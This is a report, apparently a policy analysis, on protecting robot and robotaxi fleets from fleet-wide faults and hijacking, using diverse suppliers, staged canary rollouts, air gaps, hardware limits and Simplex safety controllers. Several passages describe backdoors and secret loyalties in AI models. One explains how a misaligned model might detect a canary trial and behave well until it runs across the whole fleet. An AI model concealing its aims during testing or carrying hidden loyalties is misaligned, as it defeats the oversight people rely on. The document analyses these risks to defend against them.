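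Buying from several developers does little about a bad rule that comes from the army itself. If the contract requires every developer to put the head of state's orders above the law, five developers will deliver five models with the same fault. Forethought has a separate rule for this, under which no one person could command enough military AI systems for a coup. Using several developers also helps little if the army sends orders to all its robots through one command system, since an intruder there could give each model instructions that look genuine.

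It also depends on several developers having about equal ability, because weaker rivals could not properly audit the models of a developer that pulled far ahead. More projects mean more places from which a spy could steal a dangerous model. Forethought accepts that a single project might be easier to secure and might reduce pressure to rush, but concludes that the risk of a coup is a reason against centralising.

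For robots that could replace soldiers, the proposal seems worth a fair amount of extra cost and some loss of quality, because tests may not detect a well-hidden loyalty. The case is weaker for a drone's guidance module, because it is very unlikely to be able to carry out a coup. The army might gain more from testing one such module thoroughly than from buying modules from three suppliers.

### Where a fleet can differ

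A buyer can diversify at many layers, from chips to AI models. The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Layer | What the buyer would vary | Independence gained |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and update servers | Each supplier has its own keys, servers and administrators | High, unless they share a cloud account or key store |
| Chips and radios | Parts from different makers | High against hardware faults, but there may be few makers |
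| Memory layout | Each machine arranges its programs differently | Moderate against takeovers, none against signed malware |
| Program code | Separate teams work from one specification | Some, but less than it appears |
| Programming language | The same program in another language | Low |
| AI model, same base | Each supplier adapts the same base model | Low |
| AI model, different bases | Base models from different developers | Good against planted flaws, low to moderate against honest errors |
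| Training method | Developers make models safe in different ways | Possibly high, but untested |
| Shared services | Separate maps, command software and communication links | None until the buyer separates them |

Separate keys and update servers are probably the most cost-effective kind of diversity. A key stolen from one supplier is useless against another's machines, and each supplier has to run an update system anyway. A buyer can also check the separation fairly easily by asking who holds the keys, which company hosts the servers and whose staff can log in to both.

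The next measure is to use AI models from different developers, mainly to protect against backdoors and secret loyalties. This works only if the buyer knows which base model each supplier started from and whose demonstrations it used. Suppliers may consider this a trade secret, or may not know it themselves if they bought the model from someone else.

Shared services are the hardest layer to vary because they let a mixed fleet work together. A warehouse that buys robots from three makers will usually want one program to assign tasks to all the robots. Anyone who takes over that program can misdirect the whole fleet, however different the robots' own software is. The owner could run a separate program for each maker, but then robots from different makers would have trouble sharing aisles.

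## Staged rollout

A staged rollout limits how many machines receive a new version of a component before the operator has seen it work, whereas buying from several suppliers limits how many machines share the component. The operator first updates a small group, called the canary group, and then successively larger ones, halting if problems appear. This works well against faults that show up quickly on many machines, but poorly against rare faults and even worse against an attacker who can choose when a fault appears.

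### From the canary group to the whole fleet

For a company with 10,000 warehouse robots, the procedure might look like this:

1. Choose 100 robots as the canary group, and a control group of similar robots that keep the old version.
2. Install the update on the canary group.
3. Let both groups do their normal work for a set time.
4. Compare them on a few measures, such as collisions, dropped loads and unplanned restarts.
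5. If the canary group does no worse, update a larger group and repeat. If it does worse, halt the rollout and restore the old version.

The robots with the update and those without it have to work at the same time. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to updating online services, warns against comparing a system before and after an update, because many other things change over time. If robots drop more parcels this week than last, the cause may be a bad update or the start of the Christmas rush.

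The operator also has to check each group's failure rate separately. In Google's example, an update makes 20% of requests fail, but only 5% of requests go to the updated machines. The overall failure rate is then 1%, which staff could easily mistake for ordinary noise.

Comparing updated robots (the canary group) with the rest is harder when they work together. If an updated robot keeps stopping in an aisle, it will delay the robots behind it, and the two groups will look equally bad. Google recommends fixed limits as well as comparisons, so a warehouse might halt the rollout whenever deliveries by either group fall below a set level. Giving the canary group its own warehouse would keep the groups apart, but they would then work in different conditions.

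The canary group should include every important kind of machine. CISA, FBI and ACSC's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), guidance from American and Australian government agencies, lists hardware brands, firmware versions, connection quality and geography among the differences to plan for. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 robots have an older gripper that the update breaks. A random canary group of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them. Choosing five robots of each hardware type would ensure that the group includes some with the older gripper.

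Climate and tasks matter for the same reason. A robotaxi trial in Phoenix won't reveal a fault that occurs only on ice, and a trial in July will encounter few school buses. Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend turning on a new driving model gradually by city, weather and time of day. But four hardware types, five climates and six tasks make 120 combinations. A group of 100 robots can't cover them all, so the operator has to decide which ones it can leave for a later stage.

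Rollouts should halt automatically because people react slowly. Suppose a rollout updates 1,000 robots an hour and a fault appears within minutes. If a monitor halts the rollout after ten minutes, about 170 robots will have received the faulty update. If staff take two hours to notice the problem and agree to stop, 2,000 will have received it.

An automatic monitor can also halt good updates. If it checks 12 independent measures and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will halt about 11% of good updates. Google suggests perhaps no more than a dozen measures and warns that operators may ignore or switch off a system with too many false alarms.

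Halting a rollout protects only the machines that don't have the update yet. Bhattacharjee and Shi want updated vehicles to automatically return to their spare copy of the old version if their readings cross a limit. Once a vehicle no longer has that copy, going back takes another update.

### How much observation is enough

Some faults affect a fixed fraction of machines, such as those with a particular batch of sensors. If the fraction is r, the chance that n randomly chosen machines all escape the fault is (1 − r)^n. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the operator needs

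(1 − r)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

If 300 updated robots show no failure, the operator can rule out a fault that affects 1% or more of machines with 95% confidence. A fault that affects 0.1% could easily go undetected, and it would hit about ten robots in a fleet of 10,000.

Other faults can occur on any machine but rarely do, so the chance of seeing one depends on the total operating time across all machines. If a fault appears on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance of seeing it at least once in H hours is 1 − e^(−H/10,000). A hundred robots running for a full day provide 2,400 hours, which gives a 21% chance. Reaching 95% takes 30,000 hours, or 12.5 days with the same 100 robots.

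The operator could get the same number of hours from 1,250 robots in one day. That would give an answer sooner but put more robots at risk. A one-day trial would also miss faults that build up slowly, however many robots took part. For example, a program might gradually fill a robot's memory and crash it after ten days.

Here is a possible schedule for 10,000 robots that run around the clock:

| Stage | Robots with the update | Length | Total robot-hours so far | Chance of having seen a 1-in-10,000-hour fault | Chance of having seen a 1-in-1,000,000-hour fault |
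|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 day | 2,400 | 21% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 500 | 2 days | 26,400 | 93% | 3% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2 days | 122,400 | over 99.9% | 12% |

The rarer fault would probably get through all three stages. Once all 10,000 robots had the update, the fault would appear about every four days. That rate may be tolerable if the fault makes a robot drop a box, but not if it makes a robot hit someone.

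Detection takes longer if the same failure also happens without the update. Suppose robots on the old version drop a load once in 1,000 hours and the update doubles that rate. To have a 95% chance of noticing the increase, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the operator needs about 17,000 robot-hours. A new kind of failure that happened once in 1,000 hours would take only 3,000.

A rare failure can stay hidden until after a release has reached most of a fleet, as happened with Waymo's school bus fault. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, most of the fleet had the faulty release by mid-September 2025. It changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, which caused an older rule about not blocking buses to misfire. The first known case came on 22 September.

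Police issued 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. With 3,067 cars affected, that is roughly one citation per 13,000 car-days. A canary group of 100 cars would have needed more than a year for a 95% chance of receiving one. The behaviour must have been more common than the citations, because police don't see every car that passes a school bus. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October by investigating a rise in such events. A canary trial should therefore count risky behaviour as well as crashes and citations.

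### Faults that appear after the trial

These calculations assume that the fault can appear during the trial. If a backdoor is triggered by a date, place or command that comes up only later, a canary group of any size has zero chance of revealing it. An attacker who knows that a rollout takes 14 days could set the trigger for day 60, when every machine would have the backdoor. CrowdStrike's accidental fault was dormant in a similar way, since several earlier sets of rules had worked without exposing it.

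Testers can look for some triggers directly, by setting a robot's clock forward day by day or running its software in simulations of every city where it will work. Trigger phrases in commands are much harder to find this way, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^16 four-word phrases, and testing a million a second would take over 300 years. Checking the training data or monitoring the model's internal signals is more promising.

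A misaligned model may also behave well during the trial. A canary trial is harder to recognise than a laboratory test because the robots do real work, but the model might detect it from extra inspections or from a shared log showing that few other robots have its version. Operators can make the trial harder to detect by giving canary robots the same inspections as the rest and keeping version numbers out of logs that robots read.

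A model might behave well in a trial and badly afterwards even if it didn't recognise the trial. If its aims required thousands of robots, it would have no reason to act on them while it ran on only 100. Good behaviour in a small group would then be weak evidence of how the model would behave across the fleet. This remains hypothetical for robots, but it is a reason to keep monitoring closely after the last stage.

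### Ways around the stages

Staged rollout doesn't protect the fleet if an intruder controls the rollout controller, the server that decides which machines get an update and when. The intruder could send an update to every machine at once, or keep the stages and falsify the canary group's results. In Uptane's design, an intruder with only the Director's online keys could skip the stages but could not install malware across the fleet. A company could require a person with an offline key to approve each new stage, which would take little time if there are only four or five stages.

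Configuration files and live commands often bypass staged rollout. Google attributes most of its incidents to new software or new configuration, so configuration changes should be staged too. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the automated system Google uses to compare canary and control groups. The system checks changes to configuration and data as well as to programs.

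A configuration change can reach a whole fleet within a day. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car slowed but did not stop for a flooded section of road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo changed the maps and weather restrictions for all 3,791 affected vehicles that same day. Acting fast was sensible because the change only kept cars away from roads that might flood, but a mistaken or malicious map could presumably spread just as fast.

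An operator can limit how many machines receive a live command at once, even though it can't test the command for two weeks before sending it. If a server could send "return to depot" to only 50 cars a minute, reaching 4,000 cars would take 80 minutes, and staff might notice an attack in that time. The limit would have to run on a separate system, or an intruder could remove it. An emergency stop may need an exception, although the Wuhan outage showed that stopping many cars at once is dangerous too.

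Davidovič and Beyer report that Google employees sometimes disregarded a failed canary test and released broken software. Repeatedly resubmitting a dangerous update is also risky, because the system learns what is normal from past releases and can eventually treat the fault as normal.

### When a faster rollout is safer

A slow rollout leaves machines exposed for longer to the flaw the update fixes. If a company updates its fleet evenly over 14 days, the average machine waits seven days. For 10,000 robots, that is 70,000 robot-days of exposure, compared with 10,000 for a two-day rollout.

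Suppose the flaw causes one collision per 10,000 robot-days. The 14-day rollout would then allow about seven collisions and the two-day rollout about one, so the faster schedule prevents about six. But the repair might have its own fault, which is more likely to be caught in time on the slower schedule. If a bad repair would cause 100 more collisions on the fast schedule than on the slow one, the fast schedule is safer only if the chance of a bad repair is below 6%.

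A small, well-tested repair is more likely to fall below such a threshold than a release with hundreds of changes. Bhattacharjee and Shi favour small, frequent updates, partly because they make it easier to find which change caused a problem. An urgent repair should therefore contain as little else as possible. Waymo's school bus repair included other changes, though these also concerned school buses.

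Speed matters more when an update fixes a security flaw. CISA, FBI and ACSC warn that attackers may take an update apart to learn what it fixes, then attack systems that don't have it yet. Three days into a 14-day rollout at a constant rate, 79% of the fleet would still be vulnerable. A schedule of hours or a few days is probably safer if attackers can exploit the flaw remotely, but 14 days is fine if they have to open up each robot.

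Even an urgent repair should usually go to a canary group first. In the collision example, delaying the repair for 10,000 robots by an hour would cause about 0.04 extra collisions on average. An hour would have been enough to reveal a fault like CrowdStrike's.

Operators can often avoid the conflict by restricting the machines first, then repairing them in stages. Waymo did this after its cars entered closed freeway lanes in May 2026. According to its filing with NHTSA, freeway trips began to resume on 25 June, four days before the last car had the new software. Waymo could suspend freeway trips because a robotaxi can usually take another road.

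School buses are harder to avoid. Waymo decided on 30 October 2025 to send out a repair, began the rollout on 5 November and finished it on 17 November. The recall report lists no restriction on driving in the meantime, and the last citation came three days before the rollout ended. Keeping the cars off the road during school runs would have reduced the risk, but it would also have removed much of the morning and afternoon service.

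### Current practice and results

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve criteria that the company applies before it releases safety-relevant software, and the on-road monitoring that follows. The company's recall filings show how long the rollouts take. The slowest rollout delivered a repair for collisions with gates and chains, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

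| Change | Vehicles | Time to reach all of them | Average vehicles per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair for gates and chains, from 7 November 2024 | 1,212 | 49 days | 25 |
| Repair for school buses, from 5 November 2025 | 3,067 | 12 days | 256 |
| Restrictions for flooded roads, 20 April 2026 | 3,791 | Same day | 3,791 |
| Repair for closed freeway lanes, from 16 June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 days | 298 |

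Waymo updated its cars about ten times as fast in 2025 and 2026 as in 2024. The urgency of the later repairs may explain this as much as any general change in practice. The filings don't give the size of the canary groups or the results that would have halted a rollout, so it is hard to judge how much protection the stages provided.

The problem with closed lanes continued after the June repair. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. A day later, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic. California then banned the company's cars from its freeways, and Waymo removed freeway trips nationwide. On 20 November, Waymo announced a new recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway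 Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a repair at the end of the month.

Eleven incidents in 40 days is about one every four days across the fleet. A canary group with 5% of the cars would have had one about every ten weeks, so even a month's trial would probably have found none. A dangerous fault can therefore be too rare to show up in a small group but common enough to get a whole fleet banned from freeways. The new incidents don't prove that the June repair was faulty, because Waymo may have changed the software again after June.

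The best measured results come from online services. Davidovič and Beyer estimate that Google's system, which evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day, has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. Groups at Google that did not use it had noticeably more serious outages, although the groups that did may have been more careful anyway. The developers considered measuring the benefit by ignoring some failed tests, but decided that too many other things affect how bad an outage gets. According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

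No vehicle or robot maker seems to have published a comparable figure, and theirs could well be lower. If an online service handles 1,000 requests a second and sends 5% of them to updated machines, those machines handle 30,000 requests in ten minutes. A hundred robots running nonstop need twelve and a half days to work 30,000 hours. An online service can also switch its users back to the old version within minutes, but a faulty robotaxi may be in the middle of a road.

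### Keeping some machines on an older version

An operator could leave the last stage unfinished and permanently keep, say, 10% of its machines on an older version. Those machines would keep working if a fault in the new version appeared months after the rollout. They would also act as a long-term control group, so the operator could notice slow changes, such as faster wear on robots' joints.

Keeping some machines on an older release protects them from a backdoor only if it triggers before they receive it. Suppose a company releases new software every month and keeps a tenth of its fleet one release behind. A backdoor in the March release would reach those machines in April, so an attacker could affect the whole fleet by setting the trigger for May. Staying six months behind would protect those machines against that trigger but leave them with more known flaws. It also would not help with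 faults already present in the older release. Waymo's recall over gates and chains, for example, covered software going back to March 2022.

CISA, the FBI and ACSC warn that customers who stay on older versions may miss important security fixes, and they want manufacturers to improve their releases so that customers have less reason to wait. A manufacturer could add each security fix to both the old and new versions, but it would have to test the fix twice, and a bad fix could still reach the whole fleet. Its servers would also have to support both versions, which might expect different maps or messages.

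The extra work of keeping some machines on an older version is easiest to justify where a complete stop would be dangerous. A hospital with 50 delivery robots might keep ten on an older version to carry urgent medicines if the rest failed. This gives much less protection against an attacker who wants to redirect the fleet, because the attacker could still use the other 40 robots.

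## Air gaps and limits that updates cannot change

Diversity and staged rollout both leave machines connected to a server that can send them new software. An air gap means that a machine has no network connection to the outside world, so an attacker needs someone to carry the malicious file to it. But an air gap doesn't protect against faults already in the software, and it delays their repair. Physical limits, such as a motor that can't move the machine faster than walking pace, restrict what a machine can do no matter what software it runs.

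### Air gaps, one-way links and cables

With a full air gap, a technician brings each update on a laptop or a drive. A one-way link, also called a data diode, is hardware that lets data through in only one direction, which Security Magazine notes can be either outward or inward. With an outward link, a robot can report its position and faults but cannot receive anything. An inward link stops a machine's secrets from leaking out but still lets a malicious update in, so it suits an intelligence agency better than the owner of a robot fleet. Under a cable-only rule, a machine may use radio for other purposes but accepts new software only through a wire while it is at rest.

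Suppose a company has 5,000 warehouse robots that each recharge at least once every eight hours, and 20 technicians who need ten minutes to update a robot by hand.

| Arrangement | What an attacker must still reach | Time to change all 5,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Full air gap | A technician's laptop or drive, or the office that prepares the files | About five working days |
| Outward one-way link | The same laptop, drive or office | About five working days |
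| Inward one-way link | The server that sends the files | Minutes to hours |
| Cable only, at charging stations on a network | The server that supplies the stations | About eight hours |

A networked charging station gives robots only limited protection, even though the connection is wired. It keeps out an attacker with a radio nearby, but an intruder who controls the server behind the stations can reach each robot when it next charges. Where a machine needs no live instructions, a link that only sends data out is a better choice, because it is as hard to attack as a full air gap and still lets the owner see faults. Neither kind of one-way link works with Uptane's full procedure, in which a car first reports its software and then receives instructions.

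### A worldwide update by cable

Airliners show that a large fleet can be updated by cable. On 28 November 2025 Airbus told airlines that about 6,000 A320-family aircraft had to go back to an earlier version of the software that handles the nose angle before their next flight. A JetBlue A320 had dropped in altitude, and Airbus suspected, without proof, that a vulnerability to solar flares was responsible. Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025) explains that engineers bring a device called a data loader into the cockpit and upload the software through a cable to prevent cyberattacks.

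By the next day airlines had repaired more than 5,000 planes, according to a French minister quoted by Travel Tomorrow. On 1 December Airbus (2025) announced that fewer than 100 still needed the repair. Waymo took 13 days to send its June 2026 freeway repair to 3,871 cars, so updating by cable isn't necessarily slower than updating wirelessly. But Airbus was restoring software with a known record, which needs less caution than a new release, and airliners, unlike privately owned cars, regularly visit airports that have engineers.

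The hurry also exposed weaknesses. Airbus first estimated that the repair would take three hours per plane, and Dawn reports that at least one major airline had too few data loaders. At that rate, an airline with 60 affected jets would need seven and a half days with one loader and 18 hours with ten. Airbus also had no live record of which software version each aircraft had, and its alert did not list serial numbers, so airlines spent much of the first day finding out which jets to repair.

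About half of all A320-family aircraft had the same suspected flaw even though nobody could send them software by radio. Airlines and factories had presumably loaded the software one plane at a time. The main limit of disconnecting machines is that they all still end up with the same fault if every technician or charging station installs the same file. Installing it slowly gives the owner time to notice a problem, as a staged rollout does. Once installed, a fault can cause harm without any connection, as a backdoor set to trigger on a certain date would.

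### RAND's proposals

Vermeer and colleagues, who warn that one update could turn millions of robots against people, list several rules that governments might adopt for mobile robots. They offer these as examples and acknowledge that each would involve trade-offs. Three concern how software and instructions reach a robot:

- A robot may install updates only at rest and wired to an authorised charging station.
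- It may receive wireless signals only from authorised controllers.
- AGI may not build or download the software that controls robots unless a person directly authorises and supervises it.

The charging-station rule would prevent an update from interrupting a moving robot. It should also keep robots up to date, since they all have to charge. Its protection against hijacking depends on where the stations get their updates. A regulator could strengthen the rule by requiring a timer in each station that the central server can't override, which would enforce a staged rollout even if an intruder controlled the server. If a tenth of the stations accepted a new file each day and each robot always used the same station, the intruder would need ten days to reach every robot.

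The wireless rule makes exceptions for an encrypted channel for an authorised person and for passengers' wireless devices in a driverless car, provided the devices are not connected to the vehicle's own systems. A carmaker would have to take "not connected" literally, because an update to the recalled Jeeps' mobile connection could interrupt drive power.

The rule on AGI would not stop an attacker, who has no reason to ask for permission. It could still work if the robot enforced it by accepting only software signed with an offline key that a person has to fetch. The value of the approval would then depend on how well that person can test the software, perhaps with the help of another AI system.

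Vermeer and colleagues also suggest keeping AGI out of robots' controllers and using narrower AI made for navigation and particular tasks. But they would allow an AGI system to generate this narrower AI, and the AGI system could then pass on a secret loyalty, although a small model with one job has less capacity for such a loyalty and is easier to test.

The same list calls for more radio equipment as well as less. It would require a secure wireless connection through which people can take control, receivers that respond to "keep away" signals near sensitive sites, and a way to shut down malfunctioning robots safely by radio. A robot shutting down would first avoid people, then critical infrastructure, and then go to a safe place to wait for repair. These features are sensible because a sealed robot that malfunctions can be stopped only by someone standing next to it. But anyone who stole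 the shutdown key could stop every robot that accepts it, and an attacker could steer drones with fake "keep away" signals.

The conflict is smaller if the radio can do very little. A separate receiver could accept only "slow down" and "shut down" commands, with no connection that would let a message install software or set a destination. Someone who stole the key could then stop the fleet but not redirect it. This seems a good tradeoff for warehouse robots, but less so for robotaxis, because stopping many of them in traffic is dangerous, as the stoppage in Wuhan showed. Separate keys for each city would at least limit how many stopped at once.

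### Stuxnet and files carried by hand

The best-known case of malicious software crossing an air gap is Stuxnet, which attacked the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) explains that these systems had no internet connection, so Stuxnet would have had to travel on a removable drive, perhaps carried unknowingly by staff. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) concludes that the attackers infected contractors, who had much weaker security than the plant and brought their laptops and USB sticks inside for work.

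The extent of Stuxnet's damage is less certain. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but note that Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway.

In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the servers that the attackers used to monitor and modify the Stuxnet campaign, but Stuxnet kept running by itself. Langner argues that the attackers could not have stopped it, because they had no way to remove the code from infected controllers. Disconnecting a fleet after an attack may likewise cut off the attacker while the malicious code keeps running.

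A robot maker's service technicians could carry malware across air gaps, as the contractors at Natanz did. A technician who looks after 50 warehouses could take an infected laptop across 50 air gaps during ordinary maintenance. Stuxnet spread in much this way to about 100,000 computers, as contractors carried it to their other clients.

Scanning drives and laptops helps mainly against known malware. Someone submitted an early version of Stuxnet to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, and the antivirus industry took about six years to recognise it. Having the robot check the maker's signature on each file should be more reliable, unless an intruder has infected the computers the maker uses to prepare and sign its files.

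Other attackers have used the same route. SecurityWeek reports that the security company ESET studied 15 years of malicious toolkits for air-gapped networks and found 17, all of which used USB drives. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a group called GoldenJackal that stole information from isolated government computers at least three times. A robot fleet could be an easier target in one respect, because sabotage, unlike espionage, doesn't require getting data back out. All 17 toolkits attacked Windows computers. Few robots run Windows, but a technician's laptop may well run it.

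Langner thinks people worry too much about connections and too little about standardisation. Power stations and chemical plants use control equipment from a handful of suppliers, often set up in nearly identical ways, so an attacker who learns to exploit one plant can attack many. Air gaps make each of those attacks more work but don't reduce the similarity between plants.

### The costs of disconnection

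Air-gapped machines get security fixes late. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), advice for owners of industrial equipment, points out that some plants run almost continuously and have only short maintenance periods for installing updates. TechTarget's *Air gapping* warns that administrators who have to install every update by hand may let the software fall out of date. Old flaws matter less while few attackers can reach the machine, but if someone plugs in an infected drive, the software may have years of known flaws for the malware to exploit.

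The owner of air-gapped machines also can't stop them remotely or see what they are doing. If 5,000 air-gapped robots each have one near miss a month, the owner may hear of only a few dozen. A one-way link that only sends data out would restore the monitoring but not the remote stop. Armies accept these drawbacks more readily because an enemy may jam the connection anyway.

A full air gap is a poor fit for robotaxis. Waymo's cars rely on remote staff and current road information, so a disconnected car would sometimes have to wait or proceed without them. RAND's exception for authorised people would allow the remote help, and requiring software updates to be made by cable might then be workable, since robotaxis return to depots to charge. But if a company treated maps as software, it could no longer change them across its fleet in a day, as Waymo did because of flooding.

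Losing a connection can set off a shutdown. NIST advises owners to decide in advance how much their equipment can keep doing without communications, so that a brief fault doesn't trigger the emergency response. For example, a robotaxi might finish its trip at reduced speed and stop in a side street.

### Limits in the hardware

A physical limit holds because it doesn't depend on software. An engineer can choose a small motor, a low gear, a joint that turns only so far or a clutch that slips when the arm pushes too hard. Vermeer and colleagues recommend such limits for robots that work near people. A gardening robot could have a low top speed, and one that lifts elderly people could have a weak grip. More generally, they want designers to give a robot no more sensors, strength or computing power than its job needs. For robots that share a workspace with people, Feng and colleagues point to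 an international specification, ISO/TS 15066, that lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate.

Take a warehouse robot that weighs 500 kg with its load. Its software would like to drive at 3 metres per second, but the motor and gears can't exceed 1.5, a brisk walk. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the braking distance as

distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

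If the robot slows by 2 metres per second every second, and needs a tenth of a second to react, the two speeds compare as follows:

| | At 3 m/s | At 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while reacting | 0.30 m | 0.15 m |
| Braking distance | 2.25 m | 0.56 m |
| Total stopping distance | 2.55 m | 0.71 m |
| Energy in a collision | 2,250 joules | 563 joules |
| Time to cross 90 m | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |

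Halving a robot's top speed with a limit that updates cannot change cuts its maximum kinetic energy to a quarter. If an attacker took over 1,000 of these robots, each would hit with at most 563 joules, about as much as an 80 kg person running at 3.75 metres per second. That could still knock someone down, and a heavy robot can crush a person against a shelf at any speed, so the robot also needs a limit on pushing force. Neither limit would stop the fleet from blocking exits or delivering crates to the wrong gate. The speed limit also makes everyday trips take up to twice as long.

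A hard-wired emergency stop is a button that breaks the circuit to the motors, so it works even if the software orders the machine to continue. It suits a factory arm, which is bolted down and draws its power through a cable. One button by the door can cut the power to a whole row of arms, and brakes that engage when the power is cut will hold their loads. A mobile robot runs on a battery and has the button on its body, so somebody has to catch up with it to press the button. This is feasible when the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second but much harder at 3. If 1,000 robots were moving out of control, people could not press the buttons fast enough, and a wall button would have to signal the robots by radio.

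### A small controller that can overrule the main one

Unlike a fixed speed limit, a safety controller has its own sensors, so it can distinguish an empty aisle from one with people in it. In the Simplex design, a complex main controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple backup controller before the machine gets into a situation the backup couldn't handle.

If the backup can only brake, the monitor has to act while there is still room to stop. When the warehouse robot is half a metre from an obstacle, the braking formula and the reaction time limit its speed to about 1.2 metres per second. The monitor would slow the robot in the same way whether the main controller exceeded that limit because of an accidental error, a backdoor or a malicious update.

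Simplex was originally meant for updates. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted factories to be able to install new software without a bug shutting down production. The usual protection was to run identical copies on several computers and follow the majority. They pointed out that upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect, because the old ones outvote them, while upgrading the majority lets any bug in the new version take control. They proposed a backup that works differently from the main controller and may perform worse, but still meets the same safety requirements, much as an oxygen mask can replace a pressurised cabin.

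*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the design on a small rover that can reach about 3 metres per second. A neural network steered the rover down a corridor, while a separate safety program with no internet access measured distances with a laser scanner. The program capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second near an obstacle and lowered the cap to 1 metre per second as the rover got closer. If the rover got closer still, the program stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the program ordered a stop within a tenth of a second.

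Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, raising the maximum from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover weaved, but the safety program slowed it near the walls and it finished the course without a collision. The test covered one 20-metre route, and they acknowledge that changing one number is not a proper cyberattack. The test does show the design's main advantage, which is that the safety program needed no information about the attack.

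The two programs ran on the same chip, kept apart by a small program called a hypervisor. Sharing a chip saves weight and power, but a flaw in the hypervisor could expose both programs. NIST notes that safety may require physical separation instead. For a fleet of heavy robots, a second chip with its own sensor seems worth the money.

The monitor also needs an accurate model of how the machine behaves. If worn brakes slow the warehouse robot by only 1 metre per second every second, its braking distance from 1.5 metres per second doubles to 1.13 metres, and a monitor designed for good brakes will act too late. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that physical damage can defeat the original design in this way, and they propose a version that allows for it. A cautious monitor has the opposite problem of acting too early. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) finds that a backup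 controller can greatly reduce performance, and suggests retraining the main controller on the cases where the backup took over. Nesti and colleagues kept their side margins small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

### Factory arms, cars and armed drones

These protections work best where stopping is safe and a slow, weak machine is still useful. A factory arm usually meets both conditions. It also stays in one place, so a fence can keep people out of its reach, and a hijacker can't send it anywhere else.

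A car needs to be fast and heavy to do its job. At 50 km/h, a two-tonne car has about 190,000 joules of energy, over 300 times as much as the warehouse robot at its limit. A fixed speed cap low enough to make the car harmless would leave it too slow to be useful. A cap that varied with the road would depend on maps or cameras, which would add software that an attacker might change. Separate automatic braking is more promising because it can stop a hijacked car from hitting what is in front of it, but its design would have to account for the risk that stopping on a fast road causes a collision from behind.

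A flying drone can't just stop, so its backup controller has to keep it in the air and find somewhere to land. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes a way to do this by running an autopilot's normal software and its safety software in separate environments. But an armed drone is built to do harm, and no limit on speed or force can ensure that it hits only the intended target. A small battery limits its range, and a safety pin that a soldier removes by hand keeps it from arming itself in storage, but once it is in the air with the pin out, software controls almost everything it does.

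### When an update can rewrite the limit

Many speed limits are only numbers in a settings file. If the update that replaces the driving software can also replace that file, an attacker can remove the limit and misuse the robot in one step. A safety controller adds little protection if it accepts updates from the same server.

Attackers have already altered safety controllers in an industrial plant. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes a 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The intruders moved from the office network through the plant's control network to the separate controllers meant to shut the plant down in an emergency, and installed malware that gave them complete control of those controllers. The plant shut down safely because bugs in the malware made several of the controllers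 detect an anomaly. The United States has blamed a Russian government research institute for the attack.

Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems* explains that these controllers accept new programs only when someone has turned a physical key on the controller to a particular position. Presumably somebody had left the key in that position, which is convenient for maintenance. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised owners to remove the key and lock it away, and to display an alarm whenever a controller is ready to accept a program. The FBI also recommends keeping safety controllers on their own network.

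Even well-separated safety controllers all run the same program, so a bug in it would affect the whole fleet. The bug would do little harm until the main software failed too. The program can also be short enough for engineers to test far more thoroughly than a driving model.

If each of 5,000 robots had a key switch, technicians would have to visit every robot to correct a mistake in the safety program. Twenty technicians spending ten minutes on each robot would need about five working days. A company could tolerate this if the program changed once every few years, but if it changed every month, the company would be tempted to connect the program to the update server.
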